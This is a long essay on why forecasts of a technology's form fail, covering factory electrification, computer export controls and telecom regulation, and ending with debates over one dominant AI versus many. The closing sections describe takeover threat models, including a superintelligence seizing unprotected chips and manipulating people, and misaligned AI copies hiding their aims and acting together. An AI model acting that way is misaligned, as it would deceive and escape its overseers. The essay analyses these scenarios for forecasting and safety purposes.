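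Much of the gain came from layout. Without shafts, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. The best arrangement was a single-storey building with materials moving through it in a line, and few owners wanted to scrap a serviceable factory to build one. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that this reluctance caused a large part of the delay, along with the price of electricity. Favorable investment conditions in the 1920s then led firms to build new plants. Electricity supplied just over half of manufacturing's power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

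This is a weaker example of failed forecasting than it looks. Advice about what to install in 1895 is not quite a prediction about 1925, and opinion changed well before most factories did. By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to take over on nearly all large tools, and the engineer G. S. Dunn expected the same for very small ones. Group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926, but anyone who had read the technical debates would have known about the alternative for thirty years.

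Power generation moved in the opposite direction, from the private plants that Carr described to a few large central stations, while motors became small and numerous. A forecaster asked whether electric power would be central or local therefore needed one answer for generation and another for motors.

### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 and planned for it to run ten years. The planners expected AI to work mainly by logical deduction from large stores of facts and rules, so they set out to build computers with many processors working in parallel, designed to run logic programs. They measured speed in logical inferences per second.

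The project produced working machines but not a new computer industry. General-purpose microprocessors sold in far larger numbers and kept improving, which left little reason to buy a special machine for logic. Later, the most successful AI systems learned from examples, which requires enormous amounts of ordinary arithmetic and very little formal deduction.

American supercomputer designers ran into the same competition from mass-produced chips. Danny Hillis, who designed massively parallel machines, bet Bell that such machines would be doing most scientific computing by 1995. The company building them went out of business. Bell concluded that parallelism was harder to put into practice than anyone had imagined. The fastest supercomputers still became about 2,000 times faster between 1987 and 1997. Bell attributed a factor of 100 to the general progress of chips, 2 to spending more on each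 machine, and 10 to replacing custom circuits with mass-produced microprocessors.

The Japanese planners were partly right that AI would need its own hardware, since developers now train leading AI models on specialised parallel chips. But these chips are specialised for arithmetic, and many descend from graphics processors that video games had already turned into a mass product. Someone judging the project in 1995 would have concluded that AI needed no special machines, which would also have been wrong.

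### Which errors were avoidable

Clarke, Bell and the Navy's panel started from equipment they knew and imagined more of it, or the same thing at a lower price. This approach often works for forecasting prices and speeds. It fails when one part changes so much that the rest of the machine no longer makes sense, as happened with the crew's quarters once the tubes were gone.

Clarke had little chance of avoiding his error, since the transistor dates from 1947. Bell had a better chance, because he already expected cheaper kinds of computer to appear and could have asked how many people would buy one at $8,000. The engineers of the 1890s had the best chance, because some factories were already trying individual motors, and the accounts would have shown how small a part of a factory's costs the calculation covered. Supporters of the computer utility made a similar mistake with Grosch's law. Like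 the engineers' calculation, it described a real saving but could not settle the larger question people used it to answer.

Pierce's method in 1954 offers some protection against overlooking the right form. He did the mathematics for several forms of satellite, and the design eventually adopted was among them. But forecasters who use this method still have to choose among the forms they list, and five years later Pierce and Kompfner still favored the wrong one. They also have to think of the right form in the first place. A factory owner in 1890 could have listed one motor, several motors or a motor for every machine, but it is much harder to see how anyone in 1945 would have listed a satellite full of transistors.

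### Misleading quotations

All these cases are well known partly because somebody got something wrong. They show that forecasts of form can fail and suggest why, but they cannot show how often this happens.

Collections of bad predictions are even less useful for this purpose. Scientific American's *Use It Better*, a list of the worst technology predictions of all time, includes the claim that there was "a world market for maybe five computers" and attributes it to Thomas Watson, the chairman of IBM, in 1943. Nobody has produced a record of Watson saying it, but Bell repeated it as genuine in his talk and defended it as a prediction that had held for about ten years. Scientific American does reject Bill Gates's supposed remark that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, for lack of evidence.

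In a 2004 paper, Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho compared the Watson story with what people published about computers between the mid-1940s and 1964. According to the IT History Society's summary, *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, they found that experts underestimated computers only before 1950. Expectations were then wildly optimistic until about 1958, when they became realistic. Schnaars and Carvalho concluded that the Watson quotation gives a misleading idea of what experts thought.

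Even if the Watson quotation were genuine, it would be a forecast of how many computers would sell, not what kind of machine they would be. Nearly half the entries on Scientific American's list are predictions that Apple or its products would fail. One entry does concern form. In 2002 Gates predicted that within five years the tablet PC, which people would write on with a stylus, would be the most popular form of PC sold in America. The forecast specified both a form and a date, and it was wrong. But a list of failed predictions leaves out anyone who predicted in 2002 that ordinary laptops would keep selling, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

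### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

A fairer test checks a whole set of old forecasts, including the successful ones. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, did this with predictions Americans made over those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not improve it. Predictions that things would stay the same were as accurate as predictions of change.

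In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) revisited one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely in the last third of the century. A panel of eight reviewers rated fewer than 50% of the forecasts "good and timely". Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker, considered Albright's method reasonable enough that scoring the list again would add little. It was using long-range forecasts to choose causes to fund and wanted to know how far to trust them, so it also commissioned Bryce Space and Technology to carry out a wider retrospective study.

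A hit rate of just under a half is better than chance. There are many more ways for an invention to fail to appear than to appear, so a list of a hundred random inventions would do far worse. The rate also depends on how bold the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener chose items they thought very likely, so getting fewer than half right means they were overconfident.

Neither Wise nor Albright reported a separate score for form. Albright's "good and timely" combines a forecast's content with its date, and he compared fields of technology with one another. Wise came closer by separating predictions of technical change from predictions of technology's effects, and he found the predictions of effects significantly less accurate. Effects depend partly on form, since a computer that only governments can afford changes different things from one in every home. But they also depend on law, fashion and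 the economy, so his result is only indirect evidence about form.

Albright recommends looking for sustained trends in which capability rises and cost falls. This is good advice for predicting what a technology will do and when. Bell took more or less this approach in 1975, and it led him to predict prices accurately but to predict poorly who would own the machines.

To find out how reliable forecasts of form are, somebody would have to split each old forecast into parts and score each part separately. Clarke's relay shows how this might work.

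| Part of the forecast | Clarke in 1945 | Outcome | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Relay and broadcast signals worldwide | Satellites did both | Right |
| Orbit | 24 hours, above the equator | The same | Right |
| Number | Three, with room for more | More than 500 active in 2021 | Right as a minimum |
| Crew | Living quarters and regular relief | None | Wrong |
| Date | Perhaps fifty years away | Twenty years | Wrong by thirty years |

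The forecast as a whole could reasonably be called a success or a failure. Most people have been generous and called it a success, because they care about the orbit and the function.

Even with separate marks, comparing form and function fairly would be hard. Many different machines would satisfy "signals will travel by satellite", while "a crew will live on the satellite" is more specific and therefore easier to get wrong. If forecasts of form failed more often in such a study, it might simply be because they contained more detail. The scorer would need to compare claims that were about equally specific, and decide how to treat the many forecasts that mention no form at all. In 1975, for example, Bell gave the price of a shared computer but did not say that most computers would still be shared in 1997, though a reader could easily have assumed he meant that.

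Without such a study, nobody can say what share of forecasts get the form wrong, or whether form is harder to predict than dates. The historical cases support a narrower conclusion, that being right about a trend is weak evidence of being right about the machine's form. Bell's price forecasts were right as far as anyone has checked, but a company that had used them to plan its products for 1997 would still have prepared for the wrong market.

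## Laws written for a kind of computer that did not last

Sweden's first privacy law, American controls on computer exports and American telephone regulation were all written with a particular kind of computer in mind. Their drafters were not trying to forecast anything, but by describing the computers they knew, they in effect assumed that computers would stay that way. Unlike a company, which can redesign its products if it planned for the wrong kind of computer, a government usually needs another law to remove such an assumption.

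### Sweden's permits for personal files

Sweden moved its tax, social insurance and population records onto large computers early, mostly in the 1960s. Swedish law also gives the public access to official documents, so companies could buy personal data from the state. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) describes the alarm this caused, which peaked with the census of October 1970. Critics feared that officials would link their records into a complete picture of each citizen. In April 1973 parliament passed the Data Act, the first national data protection law.

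Anyone who wanted to keep a computerized file on people now needed permission from a new agency, the Data Inspection Board. The government estimated that about 4,000 such files existed and expected roughly 500 more each year. At that rate there would have been 16,500 by 1998, and an office could plausibly have examined them one at a time.

The wording of the law fits this picture of a few thousand large files, each in a known place. *The Data Act 1973* (Data Inspection Board of Sweden, 1973; translation of the Act as amended to 1989) required whoever kept a file to list the premises where the processing mainly took place, and gave the Board's inspectors a right to enter them. But it defined a file very widely, as "any file, list or other notes" kept by automatic data processing and containing information about an individual. That did little harm while hardly anybody kept notes on a computer.

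Jacob Palme, a computer scientist, was a party to an early dispute over this definition. According to his *Swedish Attempts to Regulate the Internet* (1998), the authorities refused in 1978 to allow one of Sweden's first electronic bulletin boards, where users posted messages. Applicants had to specify what information a file would contain, but nobody can specify in advance what people will write to one another. The bulletin board got permission in 1979, on condition that users not discuss political or religious opinions and that the operators erase private mail after a month and all other messages after two years. The users ignored these rules. Palme openly breached the permit by keeping a tape of the public discussions, and nobody prosecuted him.

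Ilshammar's history ends in 1973, so the story of the refusal rests on Palme's word, but the statute makes it believable. Under the 1989 text, the Board had to set a purpose for each file it permitted and could make rules about deletion. It could allow a file on people's political views or religious beliefs only for "special reasons". An official who applied those sections literally to a discussion forum would have imposed something like the conditions Palme describes.

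Palme writes that legislators removed the requirement for advance permission because it took too much time as computers spread, but in the 1989 text of the Act they had only narrowed it. Everyone who kept a file still needed a licence, and some files also needed permission, including those with sensitive information and those about people who had no connection with the keeper. The Act sets out a test for granting permission but none for granting a licence, so the licence was probably little more than registration. Keeping a file without a licence could still lead to a year in prison.

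Palme also overstates the case in saying that almost all use of the Internet was illegal, because the Act exempted files for purely personal use. But the Board seems to have read that exemption narrowly. Palme reports that it refused to let someone write a book containing personal information on a computer, until the government overruled it on appeal. Another section of the Act required permission to disclose data that was likely to be processed abroad, except in countries that had joined a European convention. That rule is sensible for tapes sent by post, but not for web pages, which anyone in the world can read.

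In 1998 parliament replaced the Data Act with a Personal Data Act, which followed a European Union directive. The new law covered some records kept without computers, and it protected the freedom of speech of journalists, authors and artists. Palme objected that people outside those professions had opinions too. When someone asked the head of the Board that year whether it was reasonable to stop people from posting information about each other, she answered that the Board would prosecute abuse and leave proper use alone, but the law defined neither.

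In 1973, the government forecast how many files there would be. Even a much higher forecast would not have helped, because a "file" stopped being something an organization set up on purpose and became a by-product of ordinary writing.

### Export licences for fast computers

The United States has long required licences to export powerful computers, which are useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure that depended mostly on the processor's clock speed. Exporters needed a licence for any computer rated above a threshold. Lawmakers have since set thresholds for AI too, using a different measure of computing power.

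The thresholds quickly became outdated. In testimony to Congress in late 1997, the department's export bureau, BXA, said that the first Bush administration had defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 MTOPS, a level that many personal computers had since passed. The Clinton administration raised the definition to 1,500 in February 1994. In January 1996 it raised the general threshold to 2,000 and sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Iraq, could buy almost nothing. The table gives the rating above which an exporter needed a licence.

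| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyer | Tier 3, military buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government based the 1996 levels largely on a 1995 Stanford University study. The study called computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable and predicted that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. It argued that owners replace their machines after about two years, and that manufacturers then lose track of the old ones.

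In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported no empirical evidence that the computers were "uncontrollable". The Stanford researchers had said that tracking computers cost too much without calculating the cost, and their estimates of the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. They had also not assessed what countries of concern could do with such machines, although they had been asked to. GAO looked for other suppliers and found few. Japan and Germany had their own export controls, and American officials believed that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. The controls also had some force. IBM's East European and Asian subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations of the export laws and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

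Two years later GAO itself concluded that the controls did not work. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had connected ordinary, unlicensed computers into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for China and Russia. Clustering added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the machines. A research centre in India, a Tier 3 country, already had a cluster.

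The two reports are compatible. In 1998 GAO asked whether China could buy a fast computer from somebody else, and mostly it could not. By 2000 the relevant question was whether China could do the same work with clusters of slow computers that were not export-controlled. Licensing could not cover the cluster itself, because a licence applies to an object when it is sold and the buyer assembles the cluster afterwards.

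Still, a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was less useful than a single machine with the same rating, because the rating left out the time that computers in a cluster spend handing out tasks and exchanging results. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Livermore, another weapons laboratory, pointed out in an analysis that this would be less of an obstacle in India or China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap. Some problems cannot be divided among machines at all, and a limit on single computers could still have had an effect on those.

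The government nevertheless kept raising the limit, sometimes ahead of the market. It justified a limit of 190,000 by predicting that ten named companies would be selling computers of about that speed by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was selling one. Raising the limit therefore let countries of concern buy machines they had found hard to build.

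The departments disagreed about how much this mattered. In its reply to GAO, the State Department argued that clusters could do the same job as controlled machines in the vast majority of cases, and that weapons design could tolerate slightly slower answers. The Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful computer. State's argument is stronger for weapons design than for a battlefield system that needs its answer at once. An assessment of what particular countries could do with particular machines would have settled the question, but neither department had carried one out. Congress had required one, and GAO had been asking for it since 1998.

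By this time hardly anyone defended MTOPS as a measure. Experts in government and industry told GAO in 2000 that it was outdated because it did not measure how fast a computer moves data between its parts. However, Congress had written MTOPS into a 1998 defence law, so the president could change the threshold but not the unit. The Commerce Department cited that law in 2002 as one reason the United States had opposed a European proposal to drop the measure internationally.

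GAO also collected ideas for replacing the system. One was to rate each computer at the highest speed its owner could reach by adding processors. This would have covered a machine sold with one chip and three empty slots, but not several machines that a buyer connected together. Another was to control networking equipment, but factories around the world were already making it cheaply.

As the limits rose, the number of computer licences the Commerce Department approved fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997. The department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) gives 32 for 2001, and the department later reported 13 for 2005. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). Under the 1996 limits, an exporter would have needed a licence to sell many of those desktops to a civilian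 in China.

*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) finally replaced MTOPS with a measure called Adjusted Peak Performance and deleted the special section of the regulations on high-performance computers. A better formula could rate a finished machine more accurately, but the exporter still could not rate a cluster that a customer might assemble later.

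### Telephones and computers

In 1966, when the computer utility still seemed likely, the FCC opened what became known as the Computer Inquiry. The FCC regulated telephone companies because they were monopolies, while anyone could sell computing. Computers were being attached to telephone lines, so the FCC had to decide how far its authority went. It also worried that a telephone company might use its protected income to undercut independent computing firms.

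In its final decision in 1971, the FCC continued to regulate communication and left data processing unregulated. If a service combined the two, the FCC would classify it by its main purpose. A large telephone company that wanted to sell data processing had to do so through a separate company with its own staff, accounts and equipment.

This worked reasonably well as long as the two activities happened in different places. A clerk typed on a teletypewriter, the line carried the characters, and a distant computer processed them. Then cheap chips made it possible to put memory and a processor in the terminal. An *intelligent terminal* could store a form, check the entries and let the clerk correct them before sending anything. The clerk still used it to communicate, but some of the data processing now happened at the clerk's end of the line.

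The classification mattered a great deal to AT&T, the dominant telephone company, because a 1956 antitrust settlement confined it to regulated communications. It could not offer a terminal that counted as data processing. In the mid-1970s AT&T proposed to supply a terminal called the Dataspeed 40/4, and IBM objected that it was a data processing machine. The FCC's staff agreed with IBM, but the commissioners overruled them. In 1976 the FCC opened a second inquiry to find a better way to separate communications from data processing.

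IBM had a similar problem with its own 1956 antitrust settlement, which required it to run its service bureau as an independent business. History of Computer Communications quotes the FCC's Manley Irwin, who thought it was unclear in 1966 whether IBM was selling computer time over telephone lines or processing customers' data for a fee. IBM and its service bureau had each launched a nationwide time-sharing system, which Irwin saw as a hedge against the legal risk. He thought IBM might eventually have to convince the Justice Department that new technology had invalidated major premises of the settlement.

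The second inquiry ended in 1980, when the FCC gave up trying to sort terminals into kinds. It stopped regulating equipment on the customer's premises, whether or not the equipment could compute. For services, it distinguished *basic* service, which moves information without changing it, from *enhanced* service, which does anything more. Congress used much the same distinction in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The distinction has not ended the arguments, and the FCC has changed its mind several times about which category broadband Internet access belongs in.

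### What outlasted the machines

The parts of the Swedish law that lasted best were the rights it gave the people in the records. Under the Data Act, anyone could ask once a year, for free, what information a file held about them, and the keeper had to correct mistakes. The Personal Data Act kept these rights. They make as much sense for a laptop as for a government mainframe, and people can exercise them without anyone knowing how many files exist.

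But the requirement that every file have a stated purpose also survived, and a rule of this kind had kept the bulletin board from opening. The requirement lasted partly because the later law exempted some kinds of speech, and partly because officials did not apply it to most of what people wrote. A rule that does not fit the technology can stay in force for decades if nobody enforces it.

Through every change of threshold, the export controls required a licence for a computer of any speed if the exporter knew it would help to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This rule still applied after clusters appeared, because it concerned the buyer's intentions, but clusters made it harder to apply. A buyer could now put together a weapons computer from ordinary purchases that would not alarm any seller. Even with large machines, exporters often could not tell a civilian customer in China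 from a military one. American inspectors could confirm that a computer was in the right building, but they could not easily find out what it was being used for. By 2002 more than 700 inspections in China were still outstanding.

The FCC and the Commerce Department both had workable rules where one or a few companies controlled the supply. The FCC's authority over telephone lines lasted because most customers still had only one company to choose from, whatever equipment they plugged into the wall. Similarly, the Commerce Department expected no particular trouble enforcing controls on the most advanced computers as long as a few companies made them in small numbers.

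A bottleneck depends on the form a technology takes, though, so it can disappear when that form changes. Local telephone service remained a bottleneck for decades, but the supercomputer had largely stopped being one by 2000. A classified study warned the government in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously impair the export controls by the turn of the century, and a year later the Stanford study named clustering as one of the causes. The government used Stanford's numbers to raise the thresholds but continued to license machines one at a time.

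## One dominant AI system or many

American controls on fast computers worked best while only a few companies made the machines. Whether AI will have a similar bottleneck depends partly on whether one AI system comes to dominate the rest or many systems of comparable power exist together, which people were already debating before any of today's models existed.

Writers on AI call a world of many AI systems, rather than one dominant system, *multipolar*. Open Philanthropy gave the economist Robin Hanson $277,435 to study such worlds, which it defined as ones where several actors share control of advanced AI, instead of a single group, firm or state. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum from a single global authority running one superintelligent system to a loose network of AIs and people, with a handful of national projects somewhere between. Both ends look dangerous. A dominant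 system is a single point of failure, while in a world of many systems any of them might attempt a takeover, and more people could get help building terrible weapons.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated in a series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts, a transcript of a second debate in 2011, and Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report. Yudkowsky thought an AI might become able to take over the world within weeks or even hours of starting to improve itself. Hanson also expected enormous changes, but spread across a whole economy.

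They disagreed about how research speeds up, whether advances spread, and what general intelligence consists of. Later writers have made much the same arguments.

| Premise | For one dominant system | For many systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of research | An AI improves itself inside one project, so a lead compounds | Many organizations automate their research at about the same time |
| Spread of advances | The leader's gains stay inside the project | Firms trade, copy and share improvements |
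| General intelligence | It rests on a few deep insights | It accumulates from many small parts |

Yudkowsky explained compounding with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys one bond that pays $500 a year and says his money is now earning money, but his income rises only once, to $100,500. It would grow exponentially only if he kept reinvesting what he earned. A program that makes itself faster once and then can't improve itself further is like the single bond.

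Faster computers did not produce much compounding either, because computing speed was not what limited the work of Intel's engineers. Yudkowsky guessed that giving them computers from ten years in the past or future would change the time they took to double chip speed by perhaps a month, from eighteen months to nineteen or seventeen.

He then imagined that the engineers themselves were software running on the chips they designed. Let *y* be the amount of research time the engineers experience and *t* the time on an ordinary calendar. If chip speed grows exponentially with research time, and research time passes faster on faster chips, then in suitable units

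d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

where *C* is a constant. As *t* approaches *C*, the amount of research goes to infinity. Roughly speaking, the first doubling takes eighteen months, the next nine, and the one after that four and a half. Yudkowsky called the example "not the tiniest bit realistic", and physics would stop the process well before infinity. It does show what a strong feedback loop requires, which is that the output of research must speed up whatever was holding research back.

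Compounding is not enough to produce a single winner. If two projects each double their capability every twelve months and one is six months behind, the leader will always be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. But if the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader's relative advantage grows. The table counts only completed doublings.

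| Months since the leader started | Leader | Rival, six months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 2 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 2 |

The rival is improving exactly as the leader did and would reach 32 in another six months, if the leader allowed it to.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined the rate at which an AI's intelligence improves as *optimization power*, the skilled effort going into improving the AI, divided by *recalcitrance*, the difficulty of improving it. He also compared the length of a takeoff with the gap between projects. If a takeoff lasts weeks, it will probably be over before a rival several months behind begins its own, but a takeoff lasting decades gives many projects time to catch up. A project that finishes far enough ahead has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning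 a large enough lead in technology and other resources to let it dominate the world.

All this assumes that the rival cannot copy the leader. Hanson thought it could, or that the two would trade. In a 6 December 2008 post, he argued that AIs able to share their improvements would develop faster than an isolated one, so a secretive project would lose that advantage. Yudkowsky treated the matter as open. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a summary of his 2013 technical report, includes the question of whether to expect a "local" takeoff in one project or a "global" one in the whole economy, and describes the minimum conditions for starting a takeoff as a great open uncertainty.

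Under the last premise, whoever first had a few deep insights would have an advantage, even if they were not a large organization. Yudkowsky said in the 2011 debate that "what happens when the government tries to develop AI is nothing", though he acknowledged that this might change. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* describes as puzzling his expectation that a small institute could compete with Google or the Defense Department.

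Hanson thought the most likely route to human-level AI was *brain emulation*, in which engineers scan a human brain in detail and run a simulation of it. They would need a good copy of all the brain's parts, but not a theory of intelligence. Emulated workers would be cheap to duplicate and would transform the labour market, but many people and firms could own them.

### A cheap, sudden breakthrough

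Large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text and now power most chatbots, made the small-team scenario look outdated. Training a leading one costs a fortune and requires a huge data centre. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) estimated that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance expect LLMs to lead continuously to superintelligence. Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for AI that works like it, does not share that expectation.

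Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It repeats roughly the same structure a hundred million times and, in his view, starts out nearly blank and learns. Humans have only about 25,000 genes, which must also describe the rest of the body, so the instructions for the brain cannot be very long. Yet humans went from living on the savannah to farming and building rockets with the same brain design. He concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm for general intelligence exists, that LLMs do not have it, and that somebody will eventually find it.

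He expects a human-level AI of this kind to need about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card, even for training. Once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and thirty more person-years of work, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs. This transition might last two years at most. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that the takeoff would be fast even if the AI did not improve itself.

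Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system, but that one system would probably dominate. The first to become superintelligent would find unprotected chips to take over, profitable trades that nobody had made and people it could manipulate, and each gain would help it make the next. In Barnett's vocabulary, the ability to develop AI would be spread very widely while control ended up in one place. So even if AI becomes cheap, there may not be many comparable systems.

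The hardware estimate is hard to accept as it stands. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Storing these at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, about three thousand times the memory of a top gaming card. Nobody knows how many connections an artificial version would need, so both the estimate and this objection are rough. The argument from genes does little to support the estimate, because a short learning algorithm can still require a lot of computation. Byrnes also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, since many people are already looking for them.

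His low opinion of LLMs has held up less well. He wrote that they learn mainly by imitating human text, and that it was unclear how to get them much beyond existing human knowledge. He expected them to remain research aids, like search engines, rather than become researchers. But by Anthropic's estimate, an LLM was leading a substantial part of the company's research by August 2026. His case for a better algorithm still stands, because a method can be both powerful and wasteful, but the estimate weakens his reason for thinking the current method will reach its limits first.

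### Services and patchworks of agents

The engineer Eric Drexler disputed the assumption that general intelligence has to belong to a single agent. His starting point in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) was that AI will gradually automate AI research, because it will gradually automate human tasks and AI research is made up of them. This does not require a system that rewrites itself. Improvement could take place across an industry of tools, with some designing new algorithms, others testing them and others interpreting what customers want.

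Drexler called the result *comprehensive AI services*. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2018 talk at EA Global, he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). A translation service, for example, might know more than any human about history, chemistry and psychology, because that knowledge helps with translating difficult texts, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops. It does not need to know how to build AI, because somebody else's service built it. If services like this can cover every task, including creating new services, then a self-transforming agent adds nothing that customers would pay for and is harder to make.

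Drexler did not claim that a world of many AI services would be safe, and he warned that the services could help people build dangerous agents. He also left open who would own the services. One company could run them all, which would give it as much control as a company that owned one enormous agent.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents none of which is generally intelligent alone. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report. The first divides up the work, the second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, and the fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The first then puts the report together. With enough agents of enough kinds, and common standards that let them find and talk to one another, such a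 network might be able to do anything a person can.

The reason to expect many AI systems is mostly economic. The best general model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues think this demand will produce a great variety of specialised agents, and that progress will come to depend on systems that send each task to the right agent. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialist might still cost slightly less.

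The argument for a network of specialised systems is convincing for ordinary work but less so for AGI. Cheap specialists can take over a firm's invoices without making the network any better at the hardest problems, and customers will presumably pay for the best model to solve those. The software that assigns the tasks could also become very powerful, and its owner could exclude some agents or favour its own.

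A patchwork AGI could also develop quickly. A much better way of dividing up tasks could make a network of existing agents far more capable almost overnight. The change would be hard to recognise because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They add that some members might be human. A network that set its own goals and hired people only for narrow jobs would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

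### Many systems that fail alike

The agents in a patchwork might all be copies of one model. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the similarity of AI systems matters as much as the speed of takeoff. He mainly meant similarity in *alignment*, which is how well the systems' aims match what people want from them. He called a takeoff *homogeneous* if the systems in use are mostly alike, and *heterogeneous* if people train them in very different ways. Homogeneity is separate from the number of organizations involved.

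| | Systems alike | Systems different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One organization** | One company runs millions of copies of a model | One company trains unrelated models by different methods |
| **Many organizations** | Thousands of firms run the same open-weight model | Rival developers each use a method of their own |

Hubinger expected a fairly homogeneous takeoff, in which most AI systems are similar to one another. Because training a model costs so much more than running one, most organizations will rent or copy an existing model and adjust it. The few that can afford to train their own will probably imitate whatever worked for the first developer, since a failed training run is so expensive. And once AIs help build their successors, they may pass on their flaws.

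Suppose a thousand agents receive the same unusual instruction, and each has a 1% chance of reacting dangerously. If the agents are independent, about ten will misbehave and about 990 will be available to notice and respond. If they are exact copies that always react in the same way, the average number of failures is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none of them misbehaves and a 1% chance that they all do, leaving no agents to respond.

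Hubinger thought AIs would be either nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned, so people could not count on good systems to hold back bad ones. He also thought misaligned copies could wait for a good moment and act together, so people would get no early warning.

One critic replied that "homogeneous" means little without specifying in what respect. Developers can use the same algorithm and still fine-tune their models on very different data, which might change the models' aims. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and doesn't change its underlying aims. The critic also doubted that similar systems would cooperate so easily, since humans are similar to one another and often quarrel. Two identical agents could come into conflict just because they work for different owners. An early warning might still come from an AI that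 attempts deception but is too incompetent to get away with it.

The critic is right that similarity comes in several kinds, and Hubinger's all-or-nothing conclusion requires more of these kinds than his argument about costs supports. Cost gives people a reason to reuse models, but it doesn't establish how far later training can change a model's aims. The weaker claim that copies often share flaws is enough to make the number of agents a poor measure of safety. Tomašev and colleagues mention the similarity of copies as an advantage, because agents copied from one model should have fewer conflicts with each other. This helps them get work done, but it is a drawback when one agent is supposed to check another's work.

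### How the premises have held up

Hanson's brain emulations did not come first. Companies were selling general-purpose AI models before anyone had emulated a human brain.

The idea that AI would accumulate from many separate pieces of software has also held up poorly, as very large general models won out over collections of specialised modules. Drexler acknowledged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023) that he "had envisioned specialized systems", but a single LLM could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He also conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though he still saw little need for them.

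Drexler nevertheless judged that his abstract model fitted the new facts "quite well". It does in some ways, because customers buy AI as a service, and developers adapt general models to particular jobs to make them cheaper and more reliable. But his model is so abstract that it fits both a thousand specialised systems and one general system, so it is little help in forecasting what form AI will take, a weakness it shares with Greenberger's praise for Bush.

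Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on how much ability one system could contain, but further off on who would build it. The developers were some of the richest companies in the world, and the general models they trained needed very large quantities of chips and text. By December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released models of roughly similar ability, usually within months of one another. This is much closer to Hanson's expectation that no project would get far ahead of the others. Neither man described the actual outcome, in which a few companies each train a very general model by similar methods.

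It is harder to say whether LLMs rest on a few insights or on many small ones. A popular account holds that many successive improvements to algorithms have made LLM training more efficient by many orders of magnitude, which seems to fit Hanson's view. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes called this account somewhat misleading. He argued that, to the extent that it is true, it reflects how much LLMs depend on data and computing power, and that it would not apply to AI that works like a brain. He may be right, but nobody has built AI of that kind, so his claim about it cannot yet be tested.

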